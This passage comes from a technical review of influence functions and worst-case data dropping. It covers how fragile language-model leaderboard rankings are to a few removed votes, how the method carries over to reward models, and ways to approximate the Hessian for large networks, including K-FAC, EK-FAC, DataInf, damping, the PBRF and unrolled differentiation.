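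In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) show how this happens in ordinary linear regression with one explanatory variable. They generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point a million units away along both axes. The distant point pulled the fitted line almost exactly through itself, so the fitted slope was nearly +1. Because the point then had almost no residual, its estimated influence was also close to zero. The method therefore chose an ordinary point to drop, and refitting without that point made no important difference.

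In a second example, ten outliers sat together, away from the other 1,000 points. Dropping all ten changed the slope from 0.52 to −0.99. The method selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points as the worst ten, and the slope stayed positive after refitting without them. Adding up exact leave-one-out effects failed in the same way. Statisticians call this masking, because each outlier hides the effect of the others.

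The remedy that passed all of these tests removes the point with the largest exact effect, refits the model, recomputes all the effects and repeats. Huang, Burt and colleagues found that it could be orders of magnitude faster than some more elaborate alternatives. It too can fail on carefully constructed data.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to public rankings of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. These rankings use the Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model. Each vote is a comparison, and f is the score gap between two language models. To test whether the top k can change, they checked every model inside the top k against every model outside it, starting with the closest pairs, and stopped when a refit confirmed a swap. Checking the top one and the top five on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes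 on a laptop.

Removing two of the 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena changed the top-ranked model. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the top-ranked model in each dataset. Smaller sets may exist, so these numbers are upper limits on the minimum needed. The last column uses a different ranking rule, which the next part explains.

| Data | Judges | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share | Removals that change the top rank, using intervals |
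|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
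| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, changing the top three models required removing 29 votes, but changing the top five required removing only three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty required removing one. Every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places.

The leader and the runner-up on Chatbot Arena were two preview versions of GPT-4. Removing two votes put the runner-up in first place. In both votes it had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b in one and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in the other. Upsets like these come first in the sorted list because the ranking model gave the recorded result a low probability, which makes the gradient large. In one, a user asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred a Vicuna answer that breaks off before the end. In the other, a student asked for ideas for C++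 projects and preferred a list of general AI projects, many of which have little to do with C++. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer the GPT-4 answer each time.

The votes are not necessarily errors, since the two users may have had reasons that another model could not detect. If every surprising vote were deleted, the leaderboard would no longer measure what people prefer. But the method produces a short list of votes for a person to review, which is useful whether that person keeps or removes them.

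Whether the judges were human or AI made no consistent difference to how fragile the rankings were. On Chatbot Arena, rankings based on human votes were slightly more fragile for the top one, five, ten and twenty, and those based on AI votes were for the top three. On MT-bench, rankings based on AI votes were more fragile throughout.

MT-bench was the only language-model benchmark whose ranking did not change when 1% of its votes were removed. It consists of 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this care probably explains the result. But MT-bench also compares only six models. Its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies and may have been further apart in quality than two previews of GPT-4. The data can't separate the two explanations, because no dataset in the study has the same models judged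 both with and without this care.

### How close was the race?

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are, so a tiny change in scores can reverse the order of two models. Suppose two models have each played 2,000 games against the same opponents and won three-quarters of them. Removing two losses from one model's record raises its score by about 0.004. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is about 0.073, so removing two losses can change the order only if the other model leads by less than about an eighteenth of a standard error.

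Huang, Shen and colleagues also removed votes at random, which gives a rough measure of the actual lead. The leader on Chatbot Arena stayed in place in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the human votes, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%. To first order, removing a random fraction α of the votes shifts a gap by about √α standard errors, which is 0.1 for α = 1%. A lead of about 0.07 standard errors would explain why shifts of that size changed the leader in 23% of trials. The 0.1% trials imply a lead of about 0.06. Analysts usually treat a difference as real only when it reaches around two standard errors, so this leaderboard had no meaningful leader.

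On all the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader in 100 trials. Removing the 18 most influential votes changes the leader on WebDev Arena, but removing about 105 at random never did. The worst case is informative when votes might be missing or wrong in a pattern. Scattered clerical errors will have a much smaller effect.

Chatbot Arena's operators also publish a ranking that allows for sampling error. They resample the votes many times to get an interval for each model's score, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Near-ties then share a rank, so swapping the two GPT-4 previews would no longer count as a change. But removing 29 human votes still added another model to the group in first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues conclude that ignoring uncertainty does not explain the fragility. The use of a cut-off does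 seem to explain part of it, because a model whose interval only just misses the leader's can join the group in first place when a few votes are removed. On Search Arena, changing the interval ranking took 25 removals, fewer than the 61 needed for the ordinary ranking.

The size of the lead accounts for much of the difference between datasets. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted all the runner-up's games from Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of two. Deleting the games of the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63. The NBA result fits this pattern, since the best teams are also close in strength.

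They suggest three improvements to such rankings. Operators could ask voters how confident they are, so that the model can give hesitant votes less weight. Operators could also filter out prompts that do little to separate good models from bad ones, or send specialised prompts to people who know the subject. Finally, they could have mediators review crowdsourced judgements in more detail. All three would reduce the noise in each vote, and better prompts could also widen the gaps between models. None would separate two models that people like equally well, which should share a rank.

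### From a leaderboard to a reward model

A reward model with fixed features and a positive λ meets all the method's conditions. To test whether changing fifty comparisons could make the model score response B above response A, the company would let f be the gap between the two scores and follow the same five steps. The refit takes one training run, and its result is as conclusive as it is for a leaderboard because the minimiser is unique.

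The theory of Broderick and colleagues also implies that the estimated effect of removing m examples is at most √m standard errors, which gives a quick check before any sorting. For fifty comparisons the limit is about 7.1, and the effect comes close to it only if those fifty carry nearly all the influence. If the influences follow a normal distribution, removing the worst fifty of 100,000 moves the gap by about 0.56 standard errors. By this estimate, a score gap of ten standard errors is safe from any fifty removals, while a gap of half a standard error probably isn't. The limit does not cover masking, so a feature that appears in only a few dozen comparisons is worth checking separately.

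Other findings depend on each competitor having its own score and thousands of votes. In a reward model, responses share features, and annotators may never have compared responses A and B with each other or with the same third response. The comparisons that determine which one ranks higher can then come from unrelated prompts, so a search limited to comparisons involving A or B would miss them. Sharing features can make the ranking harder or easier to reverse, depending on how well the comparisons constrain the features in which A and B differ.

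Outliers are also a greater danger for reward models than for leaderboards. On a leaderboard, every vote counts as +1 for one model and −1 for another, so no vote can be as extreme as the point a million units away in the linear regression. A reward model's features have no such limit, so a comparison with an extreme feature difference could hide its own importance, as that point did.

A small number of removals also tells us less about a reward model than about a leaderboard. A leaderboard has only one first place, but a reward model can rank any pair of responses, and some pairs will always be nearly tied. Finding a pair that two removals can reverse would therefore reveal very little. A company would learn more by choosing the pairs that matter in advance, such as a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and measuring how many comparisons must be removed to reverse each one.

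Both steps of the method are less reliable for a network trained end to end. Heo and colleagues found low correlations for some groups of similar examples, which suggests that the sum may fail to find the worst set. One refit is also no longer enough to check the result, because random variation between training runs can reverse a close pair. The company would have to train the model several times with the selected comparisons and several times without them, and count how often B comes out ahead in each case.

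## How is the curvature calculation done for large networks?

The influence formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a linear reward model with 4,096 features, the Hessian has about 17 million entries, and a laptop can invert it in seconds. Inverting it is much harder for networks. Min and colleagues built their reward models by adding an adapter to the language model Llama-3-8B, which means they froze the original weights and trained a small set of extra ones. The adapter has 41,947,136 parameters, about half a per cent of the total, but its Hessian would have 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries and take up seven petabytes at four bytes per entry. The Hessian for all eight billion parameters would be about 36,000 times larger.

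### Solving for one product

The formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product s = H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the quantity of interest, so there is no need to store H⁻¹ itself. For the adapter, s takes up 160 megabytes. We can find s by solving Hs = v. A computer can calculate Hu for any vector u without forming H, because Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u. Each such product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

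The conjugate gradient method starts with a guess for s and improves it using one product per step, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic, it needs at most as many steps as H has distinct eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along the matrix's principal directions. Every eigenvalue must be positive. The method also works poorly when the products are noisy, so each product should use the whole training set, which means a hundred steps take a hundred passes over the data. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) points out that an exact calculation can take more computation than retraining.

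For larger networks, Koh and Liang used LiSSA, which tolerates noise, so it can estimate each product from a small random batch. It relies on the series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which also works for matrices. If the curvature a is 0.5, ten terms give 1.998, close to the correct answer of 2. If a is 0.001, the correct answer is 1,000, but a thousand terms give only 632. Rescaling the problem doesn't help much, because the steepest direction limits the step size for all the others. As a result, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps.

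### Replacing the Hessian

A network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which these solvers can't handle. The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps only the first term of each comparison's curvature, p(1 − p)∇h∇hᵀ − (1 − p)∇²h:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)∇hᵢ∇hᵢᵀ.

This approximation treats the margin h as a linear function of the parameters near θ̂. It is exact for a linear reward model, apart from the λ that regularisation adds. G never has negative curvature. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) list conditions under which the discarded part is negligible, one of which is that the model fits nearly every example. Preference data may not meet this condition, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with about a quarter of their own training labels.

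Another common substitute, the Fisher information matrix, averages the products ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for a label drawn at random from the model's own predictions. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this average is exactly G. The *empirical* Fisher matrix takes less computation because it uses the recorded labels, whose gradients are already available, but it replaces the weight p(1 − p) with (1 − p)². A comparison with p = 0.98 then gets a weight of 0.0004 and one with p = 0.02 gets 0.96, when both should get 0.0196. These errors cancel if labels occur as often as the model predicts. In the earlier record of eight wins and two losses, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is correct. The errors do not cancel in a model that has memorised its labels, and the empirical Fisher matrix then greatly underestimates the curvature.

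### What damping does to the answer

Each comparison adds curvature to G in only one direction, so the 15,000 comparisons that Min and colleagues used leave at least 41.9 million of their adapter's 41.95 million directions with no curvature. Researchers therefore add a positive constant γ, called damping, to every eigenvalue of G before inverting it.

Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 10 and 0.0001, and v = (1, 1).

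| Damping γ | Answer in the steep direction | Answer in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0999 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0100 |

Damping makes the answer much more stable. If a noisy calculation put the smaller curvature at 0.0002, the undamped answer in the flat direction would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, but with γ = 0.01 it would only fall from 99 to 98. But damping of 0.01 also removes 99% of the answer in the flat direction and almost none in the steep one. As γ grows, the answer becomes proportional to v, and the influence score reduces to plain gradient similarity, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes.

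With preference data, damping therefore shrinks the estimate most where comparisons are sparse and a wrong label can do the most damage. If a feature matters only in the earlier ten comparisons, out of 100,000, the curvature along it is just 0.000016 without regularisation. Damping of 0.001 would then cut the estimated effect of flipping a win from 0.625 to 0.0098, when the actual effect is 0.54. A larger λ would have made the model itself less sensitive to the flip, but damping only makes the estimate smaller. (For a network, damping also changes what the estimate means, which the next section takes up.)

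Stopping an iterative solver early has a similar effect. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping LiSSA after J steps of size α acts roughly like extra damping of 1/(αJ). They also tested whether flat directions matter in small image-classification networks. They used the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the actual results of retraining on many random subsets of the data and the results predicted by adding up influences. The score dropped when they kept only the steep directions, and it continued to rise as the solver made progress in the flat ones.

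### Kronecker factorisation

An iterative solver has to start again for every new v. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse proposed in 2015 to speed up training, instead builds an approximation to G that is easy to invert and can be reused for every v.

Consider a layer with M inputs and P outputs. For one token, the gradient for the weight from input j to output i is aⱼgᵢ, where aⱼ is the input and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the output. Each entry of G for this layer is then an average of four numbers multiplied together, aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ. K-FAC makes two assumptions:

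- Weights in different layers do not interact, so each layer has its own block of G.
- The inputs are statistically independent of the output gradients, so the average of aⱼaₗgᵢgₖ is the average of aⱼaₗ times the average of gᵢgₖ.

The block then depends on two smaller matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. If V is the layer's part of v, reshaped to match the weight matrix, that layer's part of the answer is S⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have 34 million between them.

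The independence assumption distorts the eigenvalues. EK-FAC, a later version of K-FAC, keeps the same principal directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. Damping then only requires adding γ to each measured value. EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers per layer, which is three times the number of weights when M = P and about five times when one is four times the other.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. To make this feasible, it left out the attention layers and, for the largest models, split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks. EK-FAC's estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's and much faster to compute, though the test measured accuracy against a modified training objective rather than retraining.

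At that scale, calculating the training gradients took the most compute. Calculating one for every pretraining sequence would take as much compute as pretraining, and the work would have to be repeated for each new query. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each query's H⁻¹v to a rank-32 approximation, with negligible error, and kept hundreds of queries in memory to compare each training gradient with all of them at once. A reward model with 100,000 comparisons avoids most of this difficulty because one pass over its data takes little compute.

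Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models because EK-FAC's error depends only on the eigenvalues. But their derivation treats G and its approximation as having the same principal directions. Hong and colleagues measured these directions in small networks and found that they matched less well in deeper ones.

### DataInf

For adapters, Min and colleagues used DataInf, a method that Kwon and colleagues published in 2024. With gᵢ for the gradient of the i-th comparison's loss, its formula is

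H⁻¹ ≈ (1/(nγ)) Σᵢ [ I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (γ + ‖gᵢ‖²) ].

The damped empirical Fisher matrix is the average of the n matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ + γI. Inverting the average is hard, but the Sherman–Morrison formula inverts each of the n matrices immediately. DataInf takes the average of these inverses as if it were the inverse of the average. Multiplying by v gives

H⁻¹v ≈ (1/γ) [ v − (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢᵀv / (γ + ‖gᵢ‖²)) gᵢ ],

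which needs only dot products between gradients.

The ten comparisons show how much error the shortcut can introduce. The squared gradient is 0.04 for each of the eight wins and 0.64 for each of the two losses. With γ = 0.01, the correct inverse is 1/0.17 = 5.9, but DataInf gives 0.8/0.05 + 0.2/0.65 = 16.3. With γ = 1, the correct inverse is 0.86 and DataInf gives 0.89. The approximation is good when damping is large compared with the squared gradients, but then the answer is close to v/γ and the curvature hardly affects it.

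### Compressing the gradients

DataInf uses the gradients repeatedly, and for 100,000 comparisons the adapter's gradients would take up 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, reducing the total to 24.4 gigabytes. They shuffled each gradient's entries, flipped the signs of a random half or so, divided the entries into 65,536 bins of about 640 each, and summed each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and sign flips. In a dot product of two compressed gradients, the unwanted cross terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Compression made the calculation 2.5 times as fast as ordinary DataInf, and in their sycophancy experiment the estimates from the two methods had a correlation of 0.93.

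The typical error in such a dot product is about 1/√65,536, or 0.4%, of the product of the two gradients' lengths. This is small for gradients that point in similar directions. But gradients in large networks are often nearly perpendicular, so this error can hide weak relationships between them.

Other methods compress each layer separately by multiplying its inputs and its output gradients by small random matrices. If both end up with 64 entries, the gradient of a layer with 16.8 million weights shrinks to 4,096 numbers, which makes an ordinary curvature matrix small enough to store and invert. However, compression may lose the flat directions even if it preserves dot products between gradients, and Wang and colleagues warn that some projection methods may discard them.

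### Low-rank and dual forms

Another way to shrink the problem is to estimate curvature from a sample of m examples. The matrix then has at most m directions with nonzero curvature, and inverting it takes only an m × m calculation. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) uses this to compute an exact inverse within the space spanned by one batch's gradients.

Outside the space spanned by the sampled gradients, a damped inverse just divides by the damping constant γ. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) measured how much this matters for a model that handles images and text. The sampled gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of −0.002, and doubling the sample increased the share of the gradient it captured by a factor of only 1.3. H⁻¹v had a cosine of 0.987 with the gradient v, so the curvature calculation had barely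 changed the gradient's direction.

Arnoldi iteration, another low-rank method, estimates the largest eigenvalues of the full matrix. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, on a small language model, Arnoldi iteration gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of examples as EK-FAC. EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.61, or 0.52 without the attention layers.

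Sun and Valaee use a dual form with one unknown for each output on each training example, instead of one for each parameter, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the dataset. This suits reward models, because a comparison has a single output, its margin. The matrix takes 0.9 gigabytes for 15,000 comparisons and 40 gigabytes for 100,000, however large the network is. The method needs a positive λ and a loss that is convex in the output. It also requires the network to behave like its linear approximation throughout training, which a fine-tuned reward model may not do.

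### Leaving curvature out

The option that takes the least compute is to replace H with the identity matrix and compare the gradients directly. *Under the Influence* traces this back to TracIn, a method that follows the training run. If a step on one example changes the parameters by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate, then the loss on a test example falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these changes over training to get its score. Gradient similarity uses only the final model, and often divides by the gradients' lengths so that a few long ones don't dominate. With comparisons, that division also removes the factor 1 − p, so a surprising label scores no higher than an unsurprising one whose gradient points the same way.

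Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits showed how misleading gradients can be without H⁻¹, but a poor approximation to H⁻¹ can be worse than none. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared several methods for finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000, using Pythia-1B, a small language model. Gradient similarity, which omits H⁻¹, scored 0.63 (where 1 is perfect) in 23 minutes. DataInf, which approximates H⁻¹, scored 0.15 in 84 minutes. The two scored almost the same on a task of tracing facts to their sources. However, these tasks measure how well a method retrieves related examples, and an example related to a query can have little effect on the trained model.

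### Does better curvature give better estimates?

Hong and colleagues compared influence estimates from five versions of the curvature matrix with the results of retraining. They used small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. The exact Hessian usually did best, closely followed by Gauss–Newton, then Gauss–Newton with each layer treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

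The next table shows how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total curvature error and to the total drop in the linear datamodeling score in an eight-layer network.

| Step | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of drop in score, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of drop in score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
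| Separating the layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Factorising each layer (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the lost accuracy. The table supports this for the curvature error at 10 epochs, but not for the lost accuracy at either stage. After long training, treating the layers separately did the most damage, and EK-FAC does this too. Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded eigenvalues below 0.0001, so the ranking of the steps might change in ordinary use. They also caution that it may not carry over to larger models.

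Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit on larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and refines it with an iterative solver, which also uses EK-FAC to speed up progress in the flat directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps and beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. On ResNet-9, an image network, the score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA averaged over several trained models. For a company with a few important queries, that improvement justifies a few hundred extra steps per query.

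### What current software can handle

Bergson, an open-source library from EleutherAI and independent researchers, offers K-FAC, EK-FAC, the empirical Fisher matrix and plain gradient similarity. It can store compressed gradients on disk for later queries and restrict the calculation to an adapter. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) timed gradient collection on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and measured accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2 (124 million parameters) 400 times on different subsets of its data. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients, had 0.18. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run and inverts no Hessian, scored 0.98. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. However, MAGIC has to rerun the training, so someone who has only the final weights can't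 use it.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200 graphics processors. The library collects gradients from an existing training program without changes to its code. It was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and for K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 3-billion-parameter model it used about a seventh as much memory as Bergson. Part of the memory saving comes from a coarser calculation, because dattri-LLM compressed each layer to 64 × 64 while Bergson used full-sized curvature matrices.

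Current software can therefore easily handle an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy has been tested only at much smaller scales than speed. Liu and colleagues timed their 110-billion-parameter runs on 512 training sequences, but the largest model on which they compared estimates with retraining had 7 billion parameters.

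## What does the estimate mean when a network has no unique minimum?

Every method in the last section returns a number for a deep network, but the derivation behind that number assumes that training reaches a minimum which moves smoothly when the data change. Deep networks usually have no such minimum, so it is unclear what change the number estimates.

### Where the derivation fails

| Property of deep networks | Step of the derivation that fails |
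|---|---|
| Many minima | The edited data no longer determine one set of parameters, so retraining may not reach θ̂(ε). |
| Flat directions (a singular Hessian) | H has no inverse. |
| Negative curvature | The final parameters are not a minimum, and extra weight on an example can raise its own loss. |
| Training that stops early | The gradient at the final parameters is not zero, so the stationarity condition does not hold. |
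| Random seed and data order | The trained parameters are not a function of the data alone. |

Negative curvature can be large. Schioppa and colleagues found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet whose regularisation was only around 0.0001. Making every curvature positive would require damping above 5, which is far larger than most of a network's eigenvalues, since most lie close to zero.

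### The proximal Bregman response

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for an objective whose minimiser does move as the formula predicts. Write θₛ for the parameters at which training stopped. With the sign of ε converted to match the earlier formulas, their objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + εℓ(z, θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The minimiser of this objective, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. The middle term represents the edit, and setting ε = −1/n removes the example. The last term penalises movement away from the current parameters, and its strength γ is the damping constant.

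The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the height of a convex loss above its tangent line at the old output. For a comparison whose margin was hₛ and is now h,

D = ℓ(h) − ℓ(hₛ) − ℓ′(hₛ)(h − hₛ), where ℓ(t) = −log σ(t).

This quantity is zero when the margin has not changed and positive otherwise, and it does not depend on the label. Flipping a label only adds the margin to the loss, and subtracting the tangent line cancels that addition. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old prediction to the new one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model gave a response a 0.9 chance of winning, lowering that to 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.037 and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.37, whichever response the annotator preferred.

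The implicit function theorem applies to this objective even if training stopped early. At ε = 0 both penalties are zero at θₛ and their sum is positive everywhere else, so θₛ is the only minimum. The Hessian there is also simple. The slope of D with respect to the margin is zero at hₛ, which removes the troublesome term containing ∇²h, and the second derivative is p(1 − p). The Hessian is therefore G + γI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and it is invertible for any positive γ. The derivative is

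dθ/dε = −(G + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

This is the damped formula from the last section. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the same invertibility check. *Steering by Influence* stresses that the formula is exact for this objective, although it began as an approximation for a different objective.

This result changes how we should interpret damping. In the last section's example of a feature that only ten comparisons constrain, damping cut the estimated effect of a flip to 0.0098, whereas retraining gives 0.54. The damped figure is still a good estimate of the PBRF, because the PBRF's penalty keeps the feature's weight almost unchanged.

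### The gaps between the response and retraining

Bae and colleagues start with full retraining and reach a practical influence estimate through a series of single changes, each with its own name.

| Change | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start retraining from θₛ, not from the original starting point | Warm-start gap |
| Add the penalty (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training losses with the divergences Dᵢ | Non-convergence gap |
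| Extrapolate along a straight line from ε = 0 | Linearisation error |
| Compute H⁻¹v approximately | Solver error |

A two-parameter model can show how retraining from scratch differs from a warm start, where retraining begins at the already trained parameters. Suppose one example has loss ½(a − 1)² and another has loss ½(b − 1)². Gradient descent on both examples from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Without the second example, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), but from (1, 1) it stays there because the remaining loss is already at its minimum. The influence estimate for removing the second example is also zero, since the model fits that example perfectly. The estimate therefore matches the warm-start result but doesn't include the change in b from 1 to 0 that results from retraining from scratch.

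The non-convergence gap arises because an unfinished model keeps improving with more training, even if the data isn't edited. Bae and colleagues regard this improvement as a nuisance. The divergences remove it by making the current model optimal before the edit.

They measured these five differences in several kinds of model by deleting one random training example, and repeated this twenty times. All five were small for regularised logistic regression. In the networks, the first three accounted for most of the mismatch, and the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. The next table shows how well influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with three other measurements, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

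| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from θₛ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With twenty removals, correlations of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance, and the mixed signs in the first two columns suggest no reliable relationship. The estimates match the PBRF much more closely, though the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

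Some of the differences depend on choices a developer makes. In a perceptron trained on digits, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. This matters to a company that wants to delete fifty labels at once.

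A high correlation with the PBRF confirms that the calculation is sound, but not that the PBRF is the change the company cares about. If the company deletes its fifty labels and retrains, no penalty will keep the new model's predictions close to the old one's. The PBRF is better suited to diagnosing the current model, for instance by finding the comparisons that support one of its scores. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is enough for many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples.

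### A nearby solution that retraining may never reach

Schioppa and colleagues kept the original objective. Their local version of the theorem, described in the second section, needs a non-singular Hessian but not convexity. If the Hessian is singular, they hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the remaining directions. If training had reached a stationary point, the edited objective then has one nearby, at least with respect to the directions left free, but retraining is not guaranteed to end there.

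Two training runs can drift apart quickly even when they share every random choice. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies an existing shift in a parameter by 1 − ηa, where a is the curvature. Positive curvature shrinks the shift if the learning rate is small enough, zero curvature preserves it, and negative curvature enlarges it. With η = 0.01 and a = −5, a hundred steps would multiply the shift by about 130.

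Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between two such runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They then continued training a ResNet and BERT, a small language model, with extra weight on 16 training examples. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

This drift ruins the predictions. In another test, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples. After a few training steps, influence scores predicted the changes in BERT's loss well, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined. The researchers conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning on edited data, but that we should not expect them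 to predict the effect of retraining from scratch.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach is to calculate how an edit affects each step of training. Give an example extra weight ε and let sₜ be the derivative of the parameters with respect to ε after t steps. For gradient descent on the whole dataset,

sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)sₜ − η∇ℓ(z, θₜ), starting from s₀ = 0.

This calculation, known as unrolling, needs no minimum and no inverse Hessian. It can also account for the learning rate, the order of the data and when training stopped.

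With one parameter, constant curvature a and constant gradient g, the derivative after K steps is

−g[1 − (1 − ηa)^K]/a.

The influence formula gives −g/a. A long training run converges to this value when a is positive and η is small enough. The next table uses g = −1, η = 0.1 and K = 100.

| Curvature | Influence formula | After 100 steps | Influence formula with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
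| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

In the flattest direction, a hundred steps produce only a hundredth of the movement that the undamped formula predicts. Damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, makes the prediction nearly correct. Bae, Lin and colleagues derive this value in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), so researchers don't have to tune the damping constant by hand.

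Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a related result for networks. As a run gets longer and its learning rate decays, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence formula plus a component along the flat directions. The proof assumes that training reaches a local minimum and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions there, but it does not need convexity. At a saddle point, they expect the derivative to grow without limit. On a small regression network, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 0.9 late in training.

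Exact unrolling has to revisit every training step, so Bae, Lin and colleagues developed SOURCE, which divides training into segments and uses an average gradient and an average Hessian for each. An effect from an earlier segment is multiplied by e^(−ηKa) during a later one, where η is the learning rate, K is the number of steps in the later segment and a is the curvature, so it fades faster where the curvature is higher. This is useful if a company trains a reward model on public comparisons and then on its own comparisons, because the ordinary influence formula cannot separate the two stages.

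SOURCE with six checkpoints takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence estimates. Bae and colleagues tested it on models of up to 120 million parameters, where it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages.

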